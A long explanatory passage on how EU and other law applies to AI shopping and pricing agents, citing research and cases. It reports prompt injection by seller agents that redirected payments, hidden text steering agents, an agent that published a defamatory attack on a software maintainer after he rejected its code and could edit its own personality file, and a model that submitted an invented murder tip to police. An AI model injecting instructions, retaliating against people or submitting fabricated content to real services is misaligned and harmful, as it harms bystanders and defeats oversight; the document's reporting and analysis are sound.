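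An agent that ranks what it finds does the job of a comparison site. Such sites must disclose the main criteria behind their rankings, and Busch thinks those rules are worded broadly enough to cover agents' recommendations. He is less sure about similar duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Those duties would apply only if the agent counted as an online platform, which roughly means a service that publishes material supplied by its users.

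At the checkout, the seller must make sure the consumer "explicitly" acknowledges that she must pay, usually with a button labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a hotel booking, that only the words on the button count. Some agents operate a web browser and click that button as she would. Others order directly from the shop's computers through a standard protocol, with no button to click. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement for her.

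The seller carries most of that risk, because the order doesn't bind the consumer if the seller fails to obtain a valid acknowledgement. If a court decided that software cannot acknowledge a duty to pay, the woman could refuse to pay for a pushchair that the shop has already sent. Busch lists this among the most urgent gaps, but it's mainly a problem for shops and for companies that want to sell agents.

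### Payment and complaint

Under EU payment law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If someone stole the consumer's card or card details, she bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. These rules help her only if the payment was unauthorised.

| What happened | Did she authorise the payment? | Her best claim |
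|---|---|---|
| The agent bought an unsuitable pushchair for €290 | Yes | Against the shop, by withdrawing from the contract |
| The agent paid €420 despite the limit | Disputed | Against the shop, by withdrawing |
| A hidden instruction on a web page made the agent pay a fraudster | Disputed | Against the bank |
| A thief copied her card details and used them | No | Against the bank |

In the second row, the consumer would say that she consented to payments of up to €300. The bank would answer that it never knew of the limit, which she had agreed only with the agent's provider. For many online payments, banks must ask the customer to approve the amount and the payee, for example with a fingerprint on her phone. If she approved €420 without looking, she authorised that payment. Some payments, such as small ones, are exempt from this check, and an agent that buys on its own is most useful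 for those. Busch does not decide whether the current rules on unauthorised payments are adequate.

US debit card rules are less favourable to her. If a consumer gives her card to someone, that person's transfers are generally not "unauthorised" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The rule is about people, but a bank could argue by analogy that a consumer who gives her card details to an agent accepts whatever it buys.

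An EU consumer who buys a pushchair online can withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, sellers have had to offer an online withdrawal function, in practice another button. Busch suggests an equivalent for agents, a "withdrawal API". The consumer doesn't need one to withdraw, since an email to the shop is enough. She can return the pushchair even if the agent chose the wrong one for a bad reason, though she may have to pay the postage.

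The consumer cannot withdraw from a flight, a hotel room for fixed dates or a concert ticket, although companies often advertise agents for this kind of booking. She also cannot withdraw if the agent bought a used pushchair from a private seller, because the right to withdraw covers only purchases from traders. If the agent books a flight for the wrong weekend, the airline has done nothing wrong and the payment went through as approved, so she could probably claim only against the agent's provider. EU product liability law doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she would have to bring that claim under her contract with the provider or under national law.

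According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), a European Commission proposal would guarantee access to human customer service. That would help the consumer if the shop's own agent refuses to accept her withdrawal.

### What agents buy, and how sellers can steer them

Consumer law also bans manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, such as a false countdown or a warranty already added to the basket. Busch presumes agents are immune to some of these, such as a refusal button that reads "No, I don't care about my family's safety". He calls the overall benefit plausible but unproven, and tests from 2025 suggest it's smaller than he hopes.

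Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built imitation shops, streaming services and news sites where they could turn each manipulative design on or off, and tested six agents on them. When a page contained a single such design, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), which used 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites, manipulative designs steered agents to the wrong result in over 70% of cases, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did worse. The two agent figures are not comparable, because they depend on which designs the researchers chose, and the models are now old. But these results give little support for assuming that a better model will resist such designs.

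Agents also have habits that people don't share. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) let agents shop in a mock store and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to isolate the effect of each. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. They avoided products marked "sponsored" and favoured those the store had endorsed. In some cases a seller's software could win a substantially larger share of sales by slightly changing a product description to suit the buying agent.

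Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents and 300 business agents arranged things like meals and home repairs. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Some business agents tried to cheat by inventing awards or by planting instructions that a customer's agent might obey as if they came from its user (a prompt injection). With three of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the planted instructions redirected all payments to the cheating agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. So the woman's safety would depend heavily on which model her provider had chosen, and she may not know which it is.

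The law treats tricks that people can see differently from tricks that only work on software. A false countdown remains unlawful when an agent acts on it, because the test under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to distort the decision of the average consumer it reaches. No person sees white text on a white background that instructs software to choose the most expensive model. A court could hold that the text reaches the consumer through her agent, but the directive doesn't say so. Busch makes this point when he contrasts the well-developed rules that protect people from manipulative interfaces with the lack of any rule that protects their agents. His examples also include changes to a photograph that people can't see but that alter how an agent identifies the product.

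A shop that plants an instruction telling agents to send it money is already committing fraud, whatever consumer law provides, and a prosecutor doesn't need a law about agents to charge it. It's less clear what rule a shop would break by replying in half a second with a mediocre but truthful offer because it knows that agents take the first one.

### The Digital Services Act leaves manipulative design to other laws

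Article 25(1) of the DSA bans manipulative designs, but Article 25(2) exempts from this ban any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers. Suppose a marketplace adds a €25 warranty to the pushchair and hides the box for removing it. The directive covers this practice, so a consumer authority handles it. If the marketplace instead makes tracking much harder to refuse than to accept, a data protection authority handles the case.

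The carve-out leaves the DSA's own ban with little to apply to, since the directive applies to almost anything a company does to sell to consumers. It's also unclear what "covered" means. A design may fall within the directive's scope without being unfair under its test. On a broad reading of "covered", the DSA's ban doesn't apply to that design, even though it might have failed the DSA's test. Using an agent also raises a problem under the GDPR, which requires an indication of the woman's own wishes. If the agent clicks "accept all" on a tracking banner, she may never have known she was being asked.

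On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new rules on matters such as influencer marketing, addictive design and personalised prices. Its Article 10 would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording follows the DSA's, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would cover an airline's own website, for example, although that is not a platform. The article also refers to a blacklist of designs that are always unfair.

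The old directive already applied to the airline, so the blog overstates the change when it concludes that Article 10 closes the gap the DSA deliberately left. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that existing law often prohibited such designs but "hasn't stopped these practices from spreading". She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that has lobbied for stronger rules. She blames the complex assessments regulators had to make to show that a practice was unfair. On her account, the blacklist of ten designs is the more useful part, because a regulator would only have to show that the company used one of them.

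Article 10 refers to manipulating "consumers", and a design that manipulates only software, such as a shopping agent, does not obviously manipulate a consumer. The consumer's lawyer has a better argument under the part of the article that covers interfaces likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", because the purchase is made in her name and with her money. A sentence saying that manipulating a consumer's agent counts as manipulating the consumer would settle the matter. The Commission could also add to the blacklist without waiting for a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but they left the rules on AI agents for a later assessment.

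The proposal might even make the relationship between the two laws harder to follow. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), references to the old directive in other EU laws would become references to the new act, so the ban in Article 25 of the DSA would not apply to practices the new act covers, under Article 25(2). But *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' comments, reports that the new act is meant to give way to the DSA where the two overlap. Read literally, each law would leave a manipulative marketplace to the other. A court would be unlikely to accept that neither applies, but a platform's lawyers could argue the point at length. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks for clarification, partly because different authorities enforce the two laws.

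### Who the agent works for

An agent can harm the consumer without anyone deceiving it. Suppose two pushchairs meet her conditions. One costs €250, and its seller pays no commission. The other costs €290, and its seller pays the agent's provider an 8% commission. If the agent buys the second, she pays €40 more so that the provider can earn €23.20. She would probably never notice, because the pushchair folds and its price is under her limit. The same problem arises if the provider runs a shop and the agent favours its own products.

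Existing law applies to some of this. The EU's present blacklist includes search results that hide paid placement. In Australia, the Federal Court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in 2022 for misleading consumers about its rankings. Trivago had presented itself as a way to find the best price, but its algorithm gave weight to how much each booking site paid it. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The regulator didn't need a new law, but it did need Trivago's data and expert evidence about the algorithm. Trivago also displayed a list of prices, whereas an agent that simply buys the pushchair may show no search results where paid placement could be disclosed.

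The Digital Fairness Act contains rules for agents that buy for consumers, although the Commission had earlier emphasised dark patterns and influencers. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as making a contract, without human intervention. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* cites the law firm Bristows' view that the definition could also cover simple rule-based tools, because it doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI.

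Article 26 would apply to traders that offer such systems to consumers. The woman would have to choose one of three settings when she first uses the agent. She could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above €100, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change the setting at any time. Before she confirms a contract, the agent would have to give her the main facts, including the price and the seller's identity.

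The rule on commissions is stricter. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting she chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to stop for confirmation each time it proposed a product that would earn its provider a commission. Dolejš reports Busch as saying that the aim is to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

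He is not a neutral judge of these articles, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. The articles are a sensible start, but she would learn from the disclosure only that the €290 pushchair earns the provider money, and might not learn about the €250 one. If most agents are funded by commissions, she will also see the same notice several times a day and get into the habit of tapping "yes". Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the act's rules on addictive design will lead to a repeat of cookie banners, and the same could happen here. A duty to buy the best match for her instructions, whoever pays the provider, would protect her better, though a regulator would find it harder to check.

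Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that picks her insurance or takes out a loan for her. Commissions are common in both businesses, though, and she usually has more to lose there than when buying a pushchair.

Competition might also protect her, if she could easily switch to an agent that takes no commissions. Large shops may try to keep such agents out. Amazon won an injunction against the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, but a US appeals court set it aside in August 2026. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500. US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, that would require large platforms to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm DWT (2026). The bill responds to a worry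 that platforms' own agents could work against what users want, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

### When the seller uses software too

The law is much clearer on the seller's side. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But according to another page of the website, the airline didn't give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

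A small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada in February 2024. The airline had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies ordinary law and they would probably find it easy to follow.

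The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took the same approach in March 2026, in guidance for businesses that use AI agents with customers. A business is responsible for its agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The authority advises businesses to check regularly what their agents are telling people and to correct problems quickly. It can fine a business up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

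So a company cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. But Moffatt won because he had personally read the chatbot's answer and reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right answer by following a link, and the tribunal replied that he had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another. If his own agent had asked the question, the airline could argue that an agent can read every page in seconds and should have noticed the contradiction. A court might also ask whether he relied on a statement he never saw. A sensible judge would probably treat his agent's reliance as his own, since the loss is the same, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle this.

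Article 27 of the Commission's proposal would relax the information duties when both sides of a sale are automated, according to Legal 500. That makes sense for text that only a person would read, but sellers should still have to disclose the facts that later define what the consumer has bought, such as the pushchair's folded width.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Many companies think the EU needs no new act. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the consultation on the act that existing law already dealt with the harms. Bitkom (2026), which represents German technology companies, criticises the added bureaucracy and wants authorities to enforce present laws more consistently. Retail associations quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) are more moderate and ask legislators to concentrate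 on enforcement and genuine gaps. These groups all have an interest in fewer rules, but they may still be right.

The pushchair purchase largely supports them. The woman can return it, the product page binds the seller, and the shop is responsible for its own chatbot. Trivago's fine shows that a general ban on misleading conduct can apply to a biased ranking. Courts could also interpret the old rules more broadly, as the European judges did with the word "decision" in the credit-score case. Busch favours gradual reform, starting with updated official guidance on how the present directives apply to agents.

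He still thinks some questions can't wait for case law, because companies unsure whether an agent can make a valid contract may not offer agents in the EU. Others may go ahead, and people who buy through an agent would then have less protection than those who buy for themselves. He also compares agents with online platforms, which the EU regulated only after a few companies had become hard to dislodge.

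The industry's argument is weakest for the flight booked for the wrong weekend, payments above a limit the bank never saw, and tricks that only software can perceive. Better enforcement wouldn't help much in these cases, because an authority would first have to establish that someone had broken a rule. Article 26 would reduce the first two problems by letting cautious buyers confirm each purchase, though they would then have to do some of the work themselves. The article would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. Under the timetable cited in Busch and colleagues' collection, the whole act should be binding by 2030 at the latest. Busch quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will handle between 10% and 20% of online sales by that year.

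## A sales agent charges people different prices

A shop can use an AI agent to set prices as well as to answer questions. Suppose a 70-year-old woman in an EU country asks the agent on a shop's website about a vacuum cleaner. She never gives her age, but she has enlarged the text, types slowly and asks whether she can pay by bank transfer. The agent infers that she is probably over 65, and past sales show that such customers rarely compare prices. The agent quotes her €112 and other customers €100, and she pays the higher price.

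This is personalised pricing, in which a seller charges people different prices for the same thing because of what it knows or guesses about them. It differs from surge pricing, where everyone pays more at busy times. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a test of how well agents set prices, also distinguishes it from offering each customer a different version of a product, such as one with a longer warranty and slower delivery. Customers who pay more for a different version get something in return. The distinction is fair if the woman asked for a longer warranty, but less so if the agent offers the expensive version mainly to people who seem elderly.

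### A notice beside the price

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* describes the aim as transparency and informed choice. The shop doesn't have to tell the woman that others pay €100, or that her apparent age is the reason. A consumer authority can act against the shop if it omits the notice, but once the shop gives the notice it has met this duty and can still charge her €112, because EU consumer law generally lets traders set their own prices. The duty doesn't apply to plane and train tickets.

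New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. A retailers' association sued, arguing that the law violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The fixed wording is harder to hide than the European notice, and customers learn from it that the shop used their data. But as with the European notice, they don't learn how much more they are paying. The law also doesn't limit the price.

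Such notices may be more useful to software than to people. If the woman had a shopping agent, it could request the price again from a fresh browser session that reveals nothing about her. If the second quote were €100, she would save €12.

### The profiling and the price

Under the GDPR, the shop is profiling the woman when its agent estimates her age from her behaviour. The shop needs a legal basis for this, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers, and it has to tell her what it does with her data. If it relies on a legitimate interest, she can object. None of these rules sets a fair price for a vacuum cleaner. She could claim the €12 as damage caused by unlawful profiling, but that claim fails if the shop had a valid legal basis and informed her properly.

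The right to have inaccurate data corrected would help a 50-year-old whom the agent had mistaken for a pensioner, but not this woman, because the agent guessed correctly.

She could also invoke Article 22, because no person reviewed her price, but only if the price affected her significantly enough. European data protection authorities have said that personalised prices could qualify, for example if they are high enough to effectively bar someone from buying. An extra €12 on a vacuum cleaner is well short of that.

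### Which customers EU equality law protects

EU equality law covers more traits at work than in shops. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination by race and ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, and one from 2004 does the same for sex. Another directive from 2000 covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but only in employment and related matters such as vocational training. So EU law would require an employer to justify paying the woman 12% less because of her age, but it would not require a shop to justify charging her 12% more for the same reason.

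| Trait | Does EU law ban discrimination in goods and services? | Does the GDPR give the data extra protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | No | No |
| Disability | No | Yes, usually as health data |
| Religion | No | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | No | Yes |

In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive that would extend protection for the other four traits to goods and services. It needs the agreement of every member state, which it has never had. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, but it seems to have dropped that plan after protests.

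National law may go further. Germany's equal treatment act bans age discrimination in everyday bulk contracts, which sellers typically make with anyone on comparable terms, but it allows differences that have an objective reason. A shop might argue that a sale with an individual price is no longer a bulk contract. A court should be wary of that argument, since it would let the shop escape the ban by doing more of what the ban is meant to prevent. Irish law also bans age discrimination in the sale of goods and services. So whether the woman can challenge the €112 as discrimination depends on where she lives.

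EU law can be strict about prices where it applies. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the insurers had statistics to support the difference. But an agent can charge people differently by sex or ethnic origin without knowing either, by using a proxy that correlates with the trait, such as a postcode or first name. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged different prices by postcode, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company denied any intention to discriminate.

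A court can treat the use of a proxy as disparate impact. The woman might even claim disparate impact by sex, since women live longer than men. If 24% of the shop's female customers and 19% of its male customers are over 65, the surcharge falls on women more often. But a gap of five percentage points is probably too small to convince a court, and the shop could still try to justify the surcharge.

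The agent might also raise the price for customers whose phone battery is nearly empty, because they have less time to shop around. These customers are the kind of newly invented group that Zuiderveen Borgesius had in mind, and equality law doesn't protect them.

### The case for charging different prices

Economists do not regard personalised prices as harmful in themselves. Suppose the vacuum cleaner costs the shop €60, and that 50 customers would pay up to €120 for it and another 50 up to €80. If the shop has to choose one price, it earns €3,000 by charging €120 and selling to half of them, or €2,000 by charging €80 and selling to everyone. It will charge €120, and 50 people will go without. If it can charge the first group €120 and the second €80, it earns €4,000. Nobody pays more than before, and 50 more people get a vacuum cleaner.

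The result changes if only 30 customers would pay €120 and 70 would pay €80. The best single price is then €80, which earns the shop €2,000, compared with €1,800 at €120. With personalised prices the shop earns €3,200 but gains no new customers, and 30 people pay €40 more. Whether personalised pricing helps buyers therefore depends on the mix of customers in the market.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied data from ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charges employers for posting jobs. They estimated that personalised prices would raise the site's profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained.

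The woman's case resembles the second market, since she would have bought at €100. The agent also raised her price because she doesn't compare shops, which doesn't show how much she values a vacuum cleaner or how easily she can afford one. But a complete ban on pricing by age would end discounts for pensioners and students unless legislators made an exception for them.

### Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act

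The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would directly restrict some personalised prices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 13 would bar a trader from personalising prices through profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to process additional personal data to find out.

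Paying €12 more may not count as harm. If every higher price counted, the test would exclude almost nothing, and the shop could also describe its €100 price as a discount for everyone else. But if harm means something more serious, such as debt, most surcharges won't count. Small surcharges add up when many sellers draw the same inference about a buyer. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that algorithmic pricing could leave some groups consistently paying more. Someone whose online purchases come to €5,000 a year before surcharges loses €600 if every shop adds 12%, although each shop's share is small.

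Being 70 doesn't automatically make the woman vulnerable either. The proposal's general test of vulnerability lists age, disability, credulity, and misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair someone's judgment. Her lawyer would have to argue that her age made her especially susceptible to this kind of pricing. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to treating vulnerability as something only a few people have, because anyone may be more susceptible when tired, lonely or short of money, and companies can detect this from behaviour. A 40-year-old shopping late at night after losing his job might meet the new test, but only if his circumstances were serious enough to impair his judgment.

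The "reasonable certainty" threshold comes from existing law. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the EU's Digital Services Act uses it to ban platforms from targeting advertisements at minors through profiling. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended similar wording for advertising to minors. The threshold works better for minors than for vulnerable customers because platforms often have a user's date of birth, while shops keep no comparable record of who is vulnerable.

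An agent can also profit from a guess that is far from certain. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the vacuum cleaner costs the shop €60 and that everyone who asks would buy it at €100, for a profit of €40. At €112 the profit is €52, but only 90% of people over 65 and 60% of younger people would buy. If *p* is the probability that a customer is over 65, the expected profit at €112 is 52 × (0.6 + 0.3*p*), so the shop gains from charging the higher price once *p* is above about 56%. Few courts would call a 56% probability reasonable certainty. The shop could also let its agent raise the price directly in response to slow typing and large text, without estimating an age, and then argue that it knew nothing.

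If shops had to establish who was vulnerable, they would have to ask all their customers about their age, health and finances, which is a good reason not to require more data. But the clause also lets a shop benefit from not finding out who is vulnerable. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, proposed restricting personalised pricing in general and requiring companies to switch off personalised offers by default. The woman would then not have to prove that she was vulnerable. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that companies trade profiles with labels such as "fragile senior". A shop that bought such a label would find it hard to deny knowing that the customer was vulnerable, so Article 13 would be most useful against the least careful sellers.

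### Testing for bias without collecting everyone's data

To find out whether an agent overcharges some group, someone has to compare the prices that different groups pay, as with the pass rates of job applicants. This is legally fairly simple for age, which the GDPR doesn't count as especially sensitive. It is harder for ethnic origin. EU law bans price discrimination on this ground, but the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about it except in a few situations, such as when the customer has explicitly consented.

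Article 10(5) of the AI Act created a narrow exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with others, and delete them afterwards. A shop's pricing agent isn't normally high-risk, although systems that price life and health insurance for individuals are. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a, extending it to other AI systems and to deployers, and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The legislators accepted the wider scope in the 2026 amendment but kept "strictly necessary". Using the exception is still optional, so a shop that doesn't want to know whether it overcharges an ethnic minority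 can decline to use it.

CIPL (2026), a think tank with corporate members, argues that laws protecting people by categories of vulnerability, such as age or health, could conflict with existing safeguards for such data. That risk is real, but it is a reason to design the tests carefully rather than to give up on protecting those groups.

One way to avoid the conflict is to test with invented customers. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) created 32 fictional users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All had the same name and made equivalent requests of a personal AI agent, which chose from the same 200 flights, insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Any systematic difference in the recommendations therefore had to come from what the agent had learned about the user. A consumer authority could test the vacuum cleaner shop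 in the same way, using pairs of invented shoppers who differ only in signs of age. The test would need no real customer's data, but it would miss any signal the authority hadn't thought to vary.

The agents in this experiment worked for the buyer, and nobody had told them to consider wealth. Yet 8 of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance. Some wealthy users may well prefer better seats and more generous insurance, so this alone doesn't show that the agents served them badly. The evidence is clearer when users asked for the cheapest flight and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing from the same list, recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor. The gap in that test was about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

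Blocking financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking employment information increased the insurance gap for GPT-5.5 by 40%, probably because the model relied more on the remaining financial signals. Agents with no financial profile to consult could still infer wealth from emails. Setting a maximum price in dollars worked much better than asking for something cheap, and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models.

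### When two agents negotiate

The shop's agent could also charge people different prices by haggling, without profiling them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the most successful selling agents open far above their cost and concede gradually. Buyers who hold out pay less, while those who give in quickly reveal how much they are willing to pay. The paper likens this to first-degree price discrimination, which means charging each buyer the most that buyer will pay.

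It's unclear whether the rules on personalised prices apply when a sales agent bargains with a buyer. The GDPR defines profiling broadly enough to include evaluating someone's behaviour, and an agent that works out the most a buyer will pay from her offers may be doing that. But if her own agent makes the offers, the shop's agent is mainly evaluating another piece of software. The shop could also argue that it only bargained, as market traders have always done, and did not personalise the price.

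If prices depend on bargaining, the quality of the buyer's agent matters. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with weaker models received 9.5% less on average, so the seller's choice of model affected the price more than the buyer's did. This is bad for consumers if large shops can afford the best model.

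The agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount fell by nearly nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. The models tested are now old. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) offers a way to measure the cost of such disclosures by replaying the same negotiation with and without the revealing sentence. It uses a seller programmed to exploit the disclosed information, because AI sellers often fail to do so.

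The best evidence about real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid roughly 12% extra. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

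The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant an even deal. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the prices. Because people were assigned to models at random, the model likely caused the 12% difference. But the participants were volunteers from one company trading mostly cheap items with colleagues, so the figure may not carry over to shops.

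Ordinary contract and consumer law apply to much of what shopping agents do, so Anthropic overstates the gap when it concludes that the legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". But no EU law treats paying more because of a weaker agent as a wrong in itself. Equality law doesn't protect people who use a free agent, even if most of them are poor. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms doesn't let courts review whether a clearly stated price is fair for what was bought. German law voids a bargain that exploits someone's inexperience, but only if the price is conspicuously out of proportion to the value, which courts usually take to mean about double the market value. The buyer might have a claim against her agent's provider if it had promised to find the lowest price, and against the shop if its agent had lied to her.

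Legislators left this alone on purpose, since a market would be hard to run if courts could correct every poor bargain. They could also assume that buyers knew roughly how well they had bargained, or could ask a neighbour what he had paid. Project Deal casts doubt on that assumption when agents do the bargaining. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports suggestions for reducing the inequality, such as a basic agent for everyone or credentials that ensure agents negotiate only with others of similar ability, but says neither is likely to be easy. It also argues that agents could give people more power against large platforms, which already know far more than their users do. For ordinary shopping, fixed prices would solve most of the problem, because a buyer with a weak agent would pay the same €100 for the vacuum cleaner as a buyer with a strong one.

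## An agent spreads a falsehood about someone

In the hiring, shopping and pricing cases, the person harmed had applied for a job or tried to buy something. An agent can also harm a stranger who is not a customer, an employee or a user of the agent. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and that July a model sent a police department an invented tip about a murder.

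### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free software that scientists use to draw charts. An account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, asked the project to accept a small change meant to make the software faster. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

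Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

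The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, used OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, and switched between models from several companies. Its job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

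The agent's personality file, which Shambaugh reproduces, described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. His evidence includes two long posts, with obvious factual errors, that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. He thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter much because such attacks are now easy to carry out. But it would matter in court, because an operator who ordered the attack acted deliberately, while one who ignored the agent was at most careless.

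### The false police tip

In the second incident, the responsible company is known. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

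According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website contained no description of the killer, and the model left the name and contact fields empty. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

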